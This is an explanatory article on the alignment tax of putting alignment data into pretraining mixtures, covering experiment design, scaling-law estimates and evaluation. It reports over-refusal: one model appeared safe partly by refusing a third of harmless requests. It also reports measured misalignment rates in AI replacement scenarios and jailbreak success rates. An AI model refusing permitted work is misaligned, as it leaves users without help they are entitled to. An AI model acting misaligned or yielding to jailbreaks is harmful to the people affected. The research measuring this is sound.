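# Trade-offs between capability and safety in pretraining data mixtures

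## Mixture weights, alignment data and the alignment tax

A large language model learns by predicting text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make each actual next token more probable. The model's abilities depend heavily on that text. For example, a model trained on little code will write poor code. Developers therefore choose their sources deliberately and decide how much of each to use. The resulting combination is the pretraining data mixture.

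Developers choose mixture weights mostly with capability in mind. Some now also include alignment data, which is text meant to change how the model behaves, such as stories in which an AI system acts well. Because this text displaces other training text, it may make the model less capable, perhaps slightly worse at mathematics or less knowledgeable about the world. Anyone who wants the safety benefit will want to know the size of this loss, called the alignment tax.

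### Training stages and the token budget

Models are trained in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives figures for the largest. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. For this model, it covered 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in several languages. Midtraining keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, more carefully curated dataset with more long documents, reasoning and code, about 1.9 trillion tokens in this case. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It combines supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and the algorithm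 makes successful behaviour more likely.

The token budget is the number of tokens a developer can afford to train on. Research on scaling describes what a budget of a given size buys, while data strategy, as Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, put it, determines which examples fill the budget. Mixture weights are the usual tool for this. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define a mixture over *n* sources as a list of weights

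$$k_1, \dots, k_n, \qquad k_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i = 1,$$

where each weight is the probability of sampling from that source during training. With a budget of *B* tokens, source *i* supplies about *k<sub>i</sub>B* of them, so a weight of 0.01 in a budget of 6 trillion tokens comes to 60 billion. Because the weights sum to one, no source can gain share unless another loses it. When alignment data gains, the loss of other tokens is called displacement.

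Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, provides a real example of mixture weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, and itemise the midtraining mixture. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of other models trained on the same pretraining corpus, lists the pretraining weights.

| Source | Share of pretraining | Share of midtraining |
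|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.4% |
| Science PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | – |
| Synthetic questions and answers, reasoning traces, instructions | – | 28.3% |

The two columns describe stages of very different size, which makes percentages easy to misread. If a developer put 5 billion tokens of alignment data into Olmo 3's midtraining, the data's stage share (its fraction of the tokens in that stage) would be 5%, but its overall share (its fraction of all training tokens) would be less than 0.1%. Limits on repetition also cap the share a small collection can reach. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any source more than roughly four to seven times, and at seven repeats a collection of one billion tokens makes up just over 0.1% of a 6-trillion-token budget.

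Mixture weights trade one capability against another even when safety is not a consideration. The K2 Team compared three candidate mixtures built from the same sources. By token count, the first was 36.8% web text and 12.7% mathematical reasoning, the second was 24.5% and 23.9%, and the third leaned towards instruction data. The team used many small training runs to predict how a 31-billion-parameter model would score if trained on each mixture. The web-heavy mixture had the best predicted score on 11 of 13 benchmarks, and the maths-heavy mixture had the best on the other two, both mathematics tests.

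The web-heavy mixture had a predicted mean score of 57.4, only 2.3 points above the instruction-heavy mixture, which came last at 55.1, although the two differed by almost 14 percentage points in web text alone. An alignment share of 1% is a much smaller change, so if it lowers scores at all, the drop will probably be small and hard to detect.

### How safety enters the mixture

The most direct method is to add documents about AI behaviour. These can be essays, news reports or fiction. For example, in a short story, an AI system that manages a company's servers might learn that its operators plan to replace it and help with the handover.

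Developers can also annotate or rewrite the text they already have. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored the training text with a reward model, which estimates how much people would approve of a passage. The language model learned to predict text given its score, so a developer could later ask for high-scoring text. Rewriting goes further, because a second language model produces a new version that replaces the original in the corpus. For example, it might rewrite a forum post that jeers at a classmate, keeping the facts of the quarrel and dropping the cruelty.

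Models usually learn refusals in post-training, but developers can include them in earlier stages too, since instructions with answers already make up about 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining mixture. A typical refusal example pairs a request for a nerve-agent recipe with an answer that declines and explains why. Developers can also remove harmful text. Xu and colleagues note that a classifier was used to flag toxic passages in Dolma, an open corpus.

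These methods use the token budget differently. An added story displaces other text, while an annotation adds very few tokens per passage. A rewritten document is about as long as the original, so any loss is in content, such as facts or variety that the rewriting model dropped. When text is removed, the developer has to use more of the remaining text, repeat some of it, or train on fewer tokens.

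### The alignment tax

The worry that safety measures reduce capability predates most of this work on pretraining. The lost capability is usually called the alignment tax, though some papers call it the safety tax. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a general concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. They tested it with a very light intervention, placing a prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each task. On two sets of Python problems, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt caused a small loss that hardly depended on model size.

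A heavier intervention brought clearer losses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 with reinforcement learning on human preferences, and the model got worse at reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation from French. Their remedy was to mix pretraining text back in. The training algorithm maximised

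$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathrm{pretrain}}\!\left[ \log \pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x) \right].$$

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The β term penalises the model for drifting from the supervised model it started from, and the γ term rewards it for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. Setting γ above zero reduced the performance losses on every dataset. The model overtook GPT-3 on the commonsense test, though it still trailed on two reading tests and on translation. Raising β instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward a good deal and never fully restored the reading scores. Ouyang and colleagues cared about the alignment tax because it gives people an incentive to use the unaligned model.

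Researchers are still working on the alignment tax in post-training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned small reasoning models on SafeChain, a collection of safe answers written by a larger model. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 51.7 to 39.1 on the average of five tests of mathematics, science and code. Qwen3-8B's average rose slightly, from 84.0 to 84.3, but only because a gain of almost ten points on one coding test offset drops of between one and three and a half points on the other four tests. Larger models do not always lose less. In a second model family, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.4.

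Fu and colleagues blame two mismatches: the demonstrations came from another model that reasons differently, and fine-tuning on fixed answers doesn't account for what the model being trained would have written. When they instead corrected Qwen3-0.6B token by token on its own fresh answers, it kept an average of 48.0 and gave far fewer harmful responses than after SafeChain.

An alignment tax that comes from the pretraining mixture should work differently. Fine-tuning changes a finished model and can overwrite parts of it, and *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the tax as the forgetting of pretrained abilities. During pretraining, the model keeps training on code and web text while it learns from the alignment data, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues needed their extra term to produce. It also has no settled style of reasoning yet that demonstrations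 from another source could disrupt. The model should mainly lose what it would have learned from the pages and proofs that alignment data displaces and, when harmful text is removed, the knowledge that text contained. Midtraining falls somewhere in between, because it moves an already knowledgeable model onto new material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reserves a tenth of the midtraining tokens for retained pretraining data, partly to preserve base knowledge.

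This suggests that a data tax should be milder per token than a fine-tuning tax, though the argument is no substitute for measurement. A data tax is also harder to fix. A developer can change the fine-tuning recipe and rerun that stage fairly cheaply, but one who discovers a loss after pretraining must accept it or pay to pretrain again.

### Pareto dominance

How much capability to give up for safety is a matter of judgement, but some options are worse whatever one's judgement. One option *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options that no other option dominates. Take three invented models:

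| Model | Capability (problems solved) | Safety (harmful requests refused) |
|---|---|---|
| A: no alignment data | 70% | 80% |
| B: added stories about AI | 68% | 92% |
| C: crude removal of harmful text | 67% | 85% |

B scores higher than C on both measures, so B dominates C, and someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is more capable and B is safer, so the frontier consists of A and B. Moving from A to B lowers capability by two points and raises safety by twelve, but the frontier does not determine whether that trade is worthwhile. A new mixture that scored 70% and 92% would dominate all three models, and its alignment tax relative to A would be zero.

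Whether one method dominates another depends on which objectives are compared. On Qwen3-0.6B, Fu and colleagues' method beats SafeChain on both reasoning and a composite safety score. But the resulting model refuses 6.4% of harmless requests, compared with 2.5% after SafeChain. If over-refusal is treated as a separate objective, neither method dominates the other.

To place a real mixture on such a chart, a developer has to know what the alignment data displaces, what the model gains, and whether the capability loss can be distinguished from noise. Taking one percentage point of the mixture from Olmo 3's web pages removes about one web token in 76, while taking it from the mathematics data removes almost three tokens in ten. The gain has to be measured on tests that do more than repeat the alignment data, and checked again after post-training. Two runs on the same mixture will not score exactly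 alike, and Ettinger and colleagues warn that differences between small models are often hard to distinguish from benchmark noise. If scores vary by two points from run to run, the capability gap between A and B may not exist.

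## Deciding which tokens the alignment data replaces

Suppose a developer plans to train on 500 billion tokens and has 5 billion tokens of stories about well-behaved AI. The developer can add the stories to the planned corpus or replace part of it with them. Experimenters have done both, and the two kinds of run test different things. A finding that 1% alignment data lowered benchmark scores by two points is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens the model would otherwise have been trained on.

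### Four designs

The simplest design keeps the whole corpus and adds the alignment data to it, for a total of 505 billion tokens. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) call this the additive setting in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, where they faced the same choice with code. In their additive runs, they trained models of 374 million parameters on 132 billion tokens of English plus increasing amounts of code. In their "competitive" runs, code replaced English and the total stayed at 132 billion tokens. Every additive model trains on all the English, so too little English cannot explain a drop in its scores. But the additive models with more code also get more training, up to twice as much.

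An additive run displaces no text, so it cannot measure the effect of displacement. The comparison also slightly favours the alignment data, since extra training on almost any text helps a little. But it can show whether the alignment text does harm by itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used this design, adding 5 billion synthetic tokens to 500 billion from the web, so lost web text cannot explain any drop in its models' scores. Likewise, lost clean text cannot explain a drop in an experiment that holds clean text constant and varies the amount of toxic text added to it.

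Petty and colleagues defend the additive setting as realistic because a developer who wants better code will simply add code. One could say the same of alignment data, in which case the tax is the extra computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so training on 1% more tokens takes roughly 200 more hours. But the developer could have used those hours to train on another 5 billion tokens of web text, so the fair comparison is with a model trained that way. Petty and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training English-only baselines with as many total tokens as each mixture. Such a baseline turns an additive experiment into a replacement experiment with a slightly larger budget.

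Proportional replacement keeps the total at 500 billion tokens and shrinks every ordinary source by the same factor. If *e* is the overall share of alignment data, each old weight *k<sub>i</sub>* becomes (1 − *e*)*k<sub>i</sub>*. The ordinary sources keep their proportions to one another, so this is the cleanest way to measure the effect of displacing ordinary data with alignment data. Developers who update the weights algorithmically during training, which Chen and colleagues call dynamic mixing, should use the same schedule for the ordinary sources in every run. Otherwise the algorithm may adjust the weights in response to the alignment data and change which ordinary data is displaced.

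A developer can also make room for the alignment data by cutting only one source, usually web pages, because developers are reluctant to cut mathematics. The experiment then measures the effect of replacing web pages of a certain quality with alignment data. If the corpus held too much weak web text, scores may even rise, but any decent replacement would have raised them. Reporting that gain as a negative alignment tax would be a mistake, because it came from removing weak web text.

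The fourth design matches the tokens that models are trained to predict. Training normally computes a loss at every token, but it can mask some tokens so that they serve only as context. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) mask text so that models trained on the alignment data at different times still learn to predict exactly the same tokens, which isolates the effect of timing. Masking can also isolate the effect of learning to predict a particular set of documents, because the batches and their order stay the same.

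It does not equalise computation, since a masked token still passes through the network. It does not always equalise the amount learned either. Minder and colleagues train their filtered model on the same batches as the unfiltered one but mask the harmful documents, so it learns from 5.5% fewer tokens and no other tokens replace them.

### A control arm of neutral text

Alignment documents differ from the web pages they replace in more than subject. They are often written by a language model in a limited set of formats, and their prose is tidier and more repetitive than the web's. Any of these differences could change a benchmark score. To isolate the effect of the content, an experimenter needs a control run with the same number of synthetic tokens on a neutral subject. The same generator should write the control documents in the same formats and lengths, and they should enter training at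 the same point and be repeated the same number of times. For a story about an AI system helping its replacement take over, a good counterpart is a story about a hospital administrator helping her successor take over.

For a budget of 500 billion tokens, the possible runs look like this (in billions of tokens):

| Run | Ordinary text | Neutral synthetic text | Alignment data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
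| Baseline | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Shortened baseline | 495 | 0 | 0 | 495 |
| Neutral control | 495 | 5 | 0 | 500 |
| Alignment data by replacement | 495 | 0 | 5 | 500 |
| Alignment data on top | 500 | 0 | 5 | 505 |

The capability gap between the baseline and the replacement run is the alignment tax the developer would face. The neutral control divides this gap into two parts: the effect of replacing 5 billion ordinary tokens with neutral text, and the effect of using alignment data instead of that neutral text. This works only if the control has as many neutral tokens as the replacement run has alignment tokens. If the control had 2 billion neutral tokens and 498 billion ordinary ones, it would lose less ordinary text than the replacement run, and the second part would also include the effect of that difference.

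The choice of neutral text also matters. Worked mathematics problems would make a poor control because they are unusually useful, so the comparison would exaggerate how much capability is lost by adding alignment data. Tice and colleagues trained a model on an equal quantity of documents about misbehaving AI, which is close to a matched control, although that content is not neutral. A developer with the budget for only three runs should probably keep the baseline, the neutral control and the replacement run, because they can estimate the shortened baseline's results with a formula.

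### What the lost tokens are worth

That formula comes from research on scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and its training data. The loss here is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower is better. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted results from more than 400 models with

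$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. This is often called the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained. For a model of fixed size the first two terms are constant. If alignment data replaces a fraction *e* of the tokens, and for the moment teaches nothing at all about ordinary text, the loss on ordinary text rises by

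$$\Delta L = \frac{B}{D^{b}}\left[(1-e)^{-b} - 1\right] \approx e\,b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

The approximation holds when alignment data replaces up to a few percent of the tokens. With *D* = 500 billion and the constants in the body of the 2022 paper, *B* = 410.7 and *b* = 0.28, the data term *B*/*D<sup>b</sup>* is about 0.22 nats. Replacing 1% of the tokens with alignment data therefore raises the loss by about 0.22 × 0.28 × 0.01 = 0.0006 nats.

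Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that those constants, which come from the 2022 fit, describe them badly. The optimiser had stopped too early, and the 2022 paper had rounded the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their own fit gives 0.0004 nats.

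Newer work gives similar results. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, refitted the Chinchilla data by several methods and obtained larger exponents. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, trained a new set of models at Meta on 60% web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics. They argue that model size and data interact, so they raise the sum of the two terms that shrink as model size and data grow to a power, fitted at about 0.31. Under this coupled law, the increase in loss from training on fewer tokens also depends on model size.

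| Fit | *B* | *b* | Cost of replacing 1% of 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.0006 nats |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.0005 nats |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085 | 0.366 | 0.0004 nats |
| Czech and colleagues (*D* in billions) | 1.04–1.06 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.0003 nats |
| Videau and colleagues, additive law | 710 | 0.31 | 0.0005 nats |
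| Videau and colleagues, coupled law, 6.9 billion parameters | – | – | 0.0008 nats |

The constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 1,293 on their *B* of 2,085. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curves from the standard procedure. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest run's compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. That result applies mainly to extrapolation, and little is needed here because 500 billion tokens is at the upper edge of what Hoffmann and colleagues trained on. A range of 0.0003 to 0.0008 nats seems fair.

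A rise of 0.0004 nats lowers the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token by 0.04%. Shortening the training run by 1% would have about the same effect, and few people would expect to notice that on a benchmark.

The increase in loss from displacing other data is also too small to detect by training only the alignment model and comparing its loss with a scaling law's prediction, so measuring it requires an actual baseline run. On held-out runs not too far from the fitted ones, Videau and colleagues' best law has an average error of 0.3% to 0.9%. At a loss of about 2 nats, even a 0.3% error is about fifteen times the increase from displacement.

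Replacing a fixed percentage of tokens also raises loss less as the token budget grows. At 15 trillion tokens, the fits by Besiroglu and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues put the increase from replacing 1% at between 0.0001 and 0.0002 nats, though this is a long extrapolation. At 5 billion tokens, a plausible size for a small trial, both fits give about 0.002 nats. A small trial therefore overstates the increase in the full run several times over.

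So far the calculation treats alignment data as blank pages, and a story about an AI system is still English prose. It teaches grammar, how offices work, perhaps some facts about servers. Let *s* be the value of an alignment token as ordinary text, relative to the average token it replaces. The model then has the equivalent of *D*(1 − *e* + *se*) ordinary tokens, and the cost becomes

$$\Delta L \approx (1-s)\,e\,b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

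If an alignment token is half as useful for training as a web token (*s* = 0.5), displacement raises loss by 0.0002 nats instead of 0.0004. If the two are equally useful (*s* = 1), displacement doesn't raise loss. *s* could also exceed one, since well-written documents may be more useful than average web text, and a negative *s* would mean that the text harms the model.

In principle, an experimenter could estimate *s* from where the replacement run's loss falls between those of the shortened and full baselines. At a 1% share, the gap between the baselines is too small for this. At 20% it would be about 0.009 nats, more than twenty times as wide. But *s* is probably lower at 20% than at 1%, because a large collection of similar stories gets repetitive, so this estimate would overstate the tax at 1%. The held-out set must also contain only ordinary text, because a model trained on alignment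 documents would score better on a set that includes similar ones.

### When one source gives up all the room

The formula describes the average over a mixture. A single capability can lose much more. If source *i* gives up a fraction *r<sub>i</sub>* of the room that the alignment data needs, the share of that source which disappears is

$$e_i = \frac{e\,r_i}{k_i}.$$

Under proportional replacement, *r<sub>i</sub>* equals *k<sub>i</sub>*, and every source shrinks by *e*. Suppose the 500-billion-token budget includes a mathematics source of 25 billion tokens. Replacing 5 billion tokens proportionally across all sources removes 1% of the mathematics text, while taking them all from the mathematics source removes 20%. This source size is realistic, since its 5% weight falls between the 3.4% in Olmo 3's pretraining and the 10% in Videau and colleagues' runs. In SmolLM3, another open model, code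 and mathematics together make up 15% of the first training stage, according to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026).

As a rough estimate of the damage, suppose that loss on mathematical text followed the same kind of law, with Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent, but counting only mathematics tokens. Cutting those tokens by 20% would then raise the part of the loss that more data can remove by 8.5%, while cutting them by 1% would raise it by 0.4%. This overstates the difference, because a model also learns mathematics from code and web pages. Still, Petty and colleagues found that the mixture affects individual abilities differently. As the share of code in the corpus rose, their models improved at arithmetic and at tasks with structured output but got worse on some tests of grammar and world knowledge. An average over all these tests could have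 stayed flat despite these changes.

If a developer has tuned the mixture weights to maximise an average score, the choice of which source to cut for a small amount of alignment data should hardly affect that score. At the optimum, one more token from any source in the mixture adds the same amount to the average, because otherwise the developer could raise it by shifting weight between sources. The choice can matter more when the mixture isn't optimal, when the cut is large (20% of a source, for example), or when a user cares about one capability, such as mathematics, rather than the average.

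Repetition can make the choice easier. If the mathematics source is a collection of 5 billion tokens that the model trains on five times, cutting 5 billion tokens means training on it four times, without losing any documents. A model generally learns less from later passes over the same text than from the first, so cutting a heavily repeated source can do less harm than its small weight suggests.

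### Overall share and stage share

Tice and colleagues also tried adding their alignment data late. Their base models train on about 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which are midtraining. One variant puts 500 million alignment tokens into midtraining, where they make up about 1% of the stage. Another puts the same number into an extra final stage of 1 billion tokens, with midtraining text making up the other half. In both variants, alignment data is about 0.1% of all training tokens.

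The displacement formula uses the alignment data's share of all training tokens, because it is based on how many ordinary tokens the model missed overall. By that measure, even the 50% stage has a trivial effect, around 0.00004 nats. But the formula gives every token the same value, regardless of when it appears in training. Midtraining text is more carefully chosen and, in Olmo 3, much richer in mathematics, so 500 million tokens taken from it shouldn't be valued as average tokens.

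Text seen late in training may also affect the model more. Minder and colleagues found that alignment data protected better against jailbreaks when it was used in midtraining than when the same data was spread through pretraining, and they suggest that recent exposure is part of the reason. If so, late alignment data can do more harm per token as well as more good.

A report on alignment data should therefore give both shares, and its control must match the stage. If the final stage is 1 billion tokens and half of them are alignment data, the control should be a model given a final stage of the same length, with the same learning rates but no alignment data. Comparing it with a model that stopped 1 billion tokens earlier would count the effect of the extra stage as part of the alignment tax.

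### Causes other than displacement

Displacement at 1% should lower scores very little, so a clear drop at that share suggests another cause. One possible cause is interference between objectives. Training on alignment data changes the same parameters that the model uses for everything else, and some of what it learns may carry over to contexts where it does not belong. A model that has read thousands of stories in which an AI system stops to consult its operators may learn to predict hesitation after a plain question, and so miss test questions it could have answered. Interference depends on what the alignment data contains, so adding ordinary text may not remove it.

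Another possible cause is a late shift in distribution. When half of the last stage is synthetic stories, the model adapts to them just before training ends and may lose some of its fit to other data. Neutral stories would cause similar harm. The damage depends on the stories' share of the final stage, and spreading the same tokens over the whole run should remove most of it.

The designs above can tell the causes apart, because each cause should respond differently when the experimenter changes one thing about the run:

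| Cause of a capability drop | Add the alignment data on top | Use neutral synthetic text instead | Spread the data over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Drop disappears | Drop remains | Drop remains |
| Interference | Drop remains | Drop shrinks or disappears | Drop probably remains |
| Late shift in distribution | Drop remains | Drop remains | Drop shrinks |

Real results will be harder to interpret, since several causes can act at once. Tice and colleagues' models with alignment data scored somewhat lower on average than their baseline, even though the alignment data had displaced nothing from pretraining. They offer two explanations. First, the developers of their web corpus had tuned it heavily on some of the same benchmarks, so adding almost any untuned text might lower those scores. A neutral control would reveal this. Second, the extra documents changed the order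 in which some of the models saw their data, which alone can change scores. Pretraining was too expensive for them to repeat runs with other random seeds, so they could not say how large a difference chance alone would produce.

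## Measuring capability and safety well enough to see a small cost

A developer comparing a model trained with 1% alignment data against a baseline and a neutral control may have to detect very small differences. Displacing ordinary text with that much alignment data should raise loss on ordinary text by less than a thousandth of a nat. Interference between objectives might do more damage, perhaps lowering a benchmark average by a point. Scores can also vary by a point by chance, so the comparison needs sensitive tests and enough runs to average out that variation.

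### Loss and accuracy

Held-out loss, the loss on text the model has not trained on, is very sensitive to small changes because every token contributes to it and a developer can hold out as much text as they like. Web text, code and mathematics each need a separate loss figure, because a combined figure can hide a rise in one of them.

Loss measures capability only indirectly. A model could get worse at predicting advertising copy without losing anything a user would miss. It could also lose a rare skill, such as carrying digits in long addition, with almost no change in average loss. Loss on web text is most useful for base models, because post-training usually raises it by making the model write like an assistant.

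Benchmark accuracy is closer to what people care about, but it misses some changes in the model. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still scored as correct. A compromise is to measure bits per byte on the benchmark's answers, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Signal and Noise* on models trained on 25 corpora. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst model, and noise as the variation in score over the last checkpoints of a run, both relative to the mean score. They also checked how often two corpora ranked in the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with billion-parameter models.

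| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Same ranking, accuracy | Same ranking, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |

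At this scale, accuracy on the two mathematics tests ranked corpora about as well as chance. Bits per byte also has a weakness, because it scores one reference solution and a model may solve the problem another way. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random initial parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy rose fairly steadily during training, but the likelihood of the reference solutions improved much less steadily.

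Accuracy also depends on the answer format. MMLU tests academic knowledge with four options per question. After 210 billion tokens of training, Madaan and colleagues' models scored 25.9% when they had to name the letter of the answer, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the text of each option, the same models scored 37.5%. A larger model learned the letter format abruptly, at around 800 billion tokens. An experimenter who compared two mixtures near that point could mistake a delay in learning the format for a loss of knowledge.

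Alignment data might change how a model responds to a test's format. Minder and colleagues found that their small post-trained models picked the first option shown about 95% of the time, whatever it contained. They corrected for this by showing each question four times with the options rotated, then adding up the log-probabilities for each option. After further training on chemistry texts, the models began to answer in prose, and the probability the baseline gave to the four answer letters fell from 0.86 to 0.12. A sudden drop on a multiple-choice test is therefore a reason to check how much probability the model still gives to the letters.

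### Code, mathematics and the trouble with averages

Suppose a suite has eight tests of knowledge and common sense, one of mathematics and one of code. If alignment data lowers the model's mathematics score by five points, the average falls by only half a point. A small gain in reading comprehension could offset that drop, which is plausible when tidy English prose has replaced equations in the training data.

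Averaging doesn't always reduce noise. For 7-billion-parameter models, Heineman and colleagues found a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.6 for the average of their knowledge tests, compared with 24 for HellaSwag and 47 for TriviaQA. They recommend comparing models on individual reliable tests when the average is this noisy. A developer could report separate scores for knowledge, mathematics and code, and treat the overall average as a summary.

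Mathematics and code also need measures suited to the size of the model. Madaan and colleagues' models solved 4.1% of GSM8K and 1.5% of MATH, so their accuracy could not fall much further. For small models, bits per byte or held-out loss on solutions and source code is more informative. Accuracy becomes useful in larger models. Heineman and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio for MBPP accuracy of 0.9 at 1.5 billion parameters and 5.1 at 7 billion.

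### Safety near the training data and far from it

A model trained on thousands of stories about an AI system accepting replacement will probably accept replacement in a test scenario with the same plot. This result shows that the model learned the stories, but a developer wants to know how it behaves in situations the stories don't cover.

Tice and colleagues built this distinction into their test. For each of 2,671 scenarios, they generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faced a similar choice and acted well, and about as many in which it acted badly. They wrote no documents for another 1,503 scenarios, which came from textbooks. Documents about misbehaving AI raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 51% on the scenarios with matching documents, but left it at 40% on the others. Testing only the first set would have made the harm look more general than it was.

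Even the unmatched scenarios share a format and an author with the matched ones, so a test from another source is better. Minder and colleagues used AIRiskDilemmas, a published set of two-option dilemmas that their training data never targeted. They had AI reviewers check its 12,130 labels for risky behaviour, and the reviewers judged 43% correct, 40% borderline and 17% wrong. Removing the doubtful labels didn't change the ranking of their models, but wrong labels can still make the measured misalignment rates inaccurate.

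Jailbreak tests measure whether someone can get the model to help with something harmful. The attacks range from plain requests to prompts that another model rewrites after each refusal. Attack success rates depend heavily on the counting rule. Minder and colleagues count most attacks as successful if any of five sampled answers is harmful. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, this rule would give a success rate of 41%, so rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

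Evaluations need to measure over-refusal as well as capability and attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. OR-Bench and XSTest consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. The variants that Minder and colleagues trained refused between 14% and 17% of these requests. SafeLM, a model from another group, had a lower attack success rate but refused 33%. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, over-refusal fell to 17% and the attack success rate rose, so at least part of SafeLM's apparent safety had come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

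### Scores before and after post-training

Users interact with the post-trained model, so its scores matter most. Post-training can shrink or reverse a difference between base models. Before post-training, Tice and colleagues' model trained on stories of misbehaving AI was more misaligned than the baseline on the matched scenarios. After both models received the same post-training, it was less misaligned than the baseline. Post-training could also repair a capability loss, or expose one that tests of the base model missed because base models are poor at following instructions.

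Base-model scores still help show where a capability loss arises. If two base models are equally good at mathematics and a gap appears after post-training, the alignment data has probably changed how the model responds to fine-tuning, and a different fine-tuning recipe might close the gap. The test format should stay fixed where possible. Minder and colleagues score some multiple-choice tests without the chat format even after post-training, because the chat format can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

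### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions one could ask. If a model answers a share *p* of *N* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, has 1,838 questions. At a score of 77%, the standard error is 0.98 points, so a 95% interval extends 1.9 points either way. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, and at a score of 35%, the standard error is 1.3 points and the interval extends 2.6 points either way. A one-point loss means 18 more wrong answers on PIQA and 13 more on GSM8K.

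When two models answer the same benchmark questions, the choice of questions affects both scores, so a paired test is more sensitive. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there are 184 of these on PIQA, a tenth of the benchmark, and the baseline gets 101 of them right while the alignment model gets the other 83. That is a one-point loss, and if the models were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Even a significant result would apply only to these two trained models, and another training run of either recipe might reverse it.

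Small tests are much noisier. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for nine models that took three mathematics tests 20 times each, with only the random seed for sampling answers changed. On the smaller tests, a single question is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points. Safety tests can be small too. XSTest, as Minder and colleagues use it, has 214 requests, so an over-refusal rate of 15% has a standard error of 2.4 points.

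### Variation between training runs

Across Madaan and colleagues' ten models, the standard deviation between runs was 0.41 points on PIQA, 0.41 on GSM8K and 1.1 on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. The PIQA figure is smaller than the sampling error because all ten models answered the same questions. Variation between runs is the right measure of error for a claim that one mixture beats another on PIQA itself. A claim about physical common sense in general also has to account for sampling error, which brings the combined error to about 1.1 points.

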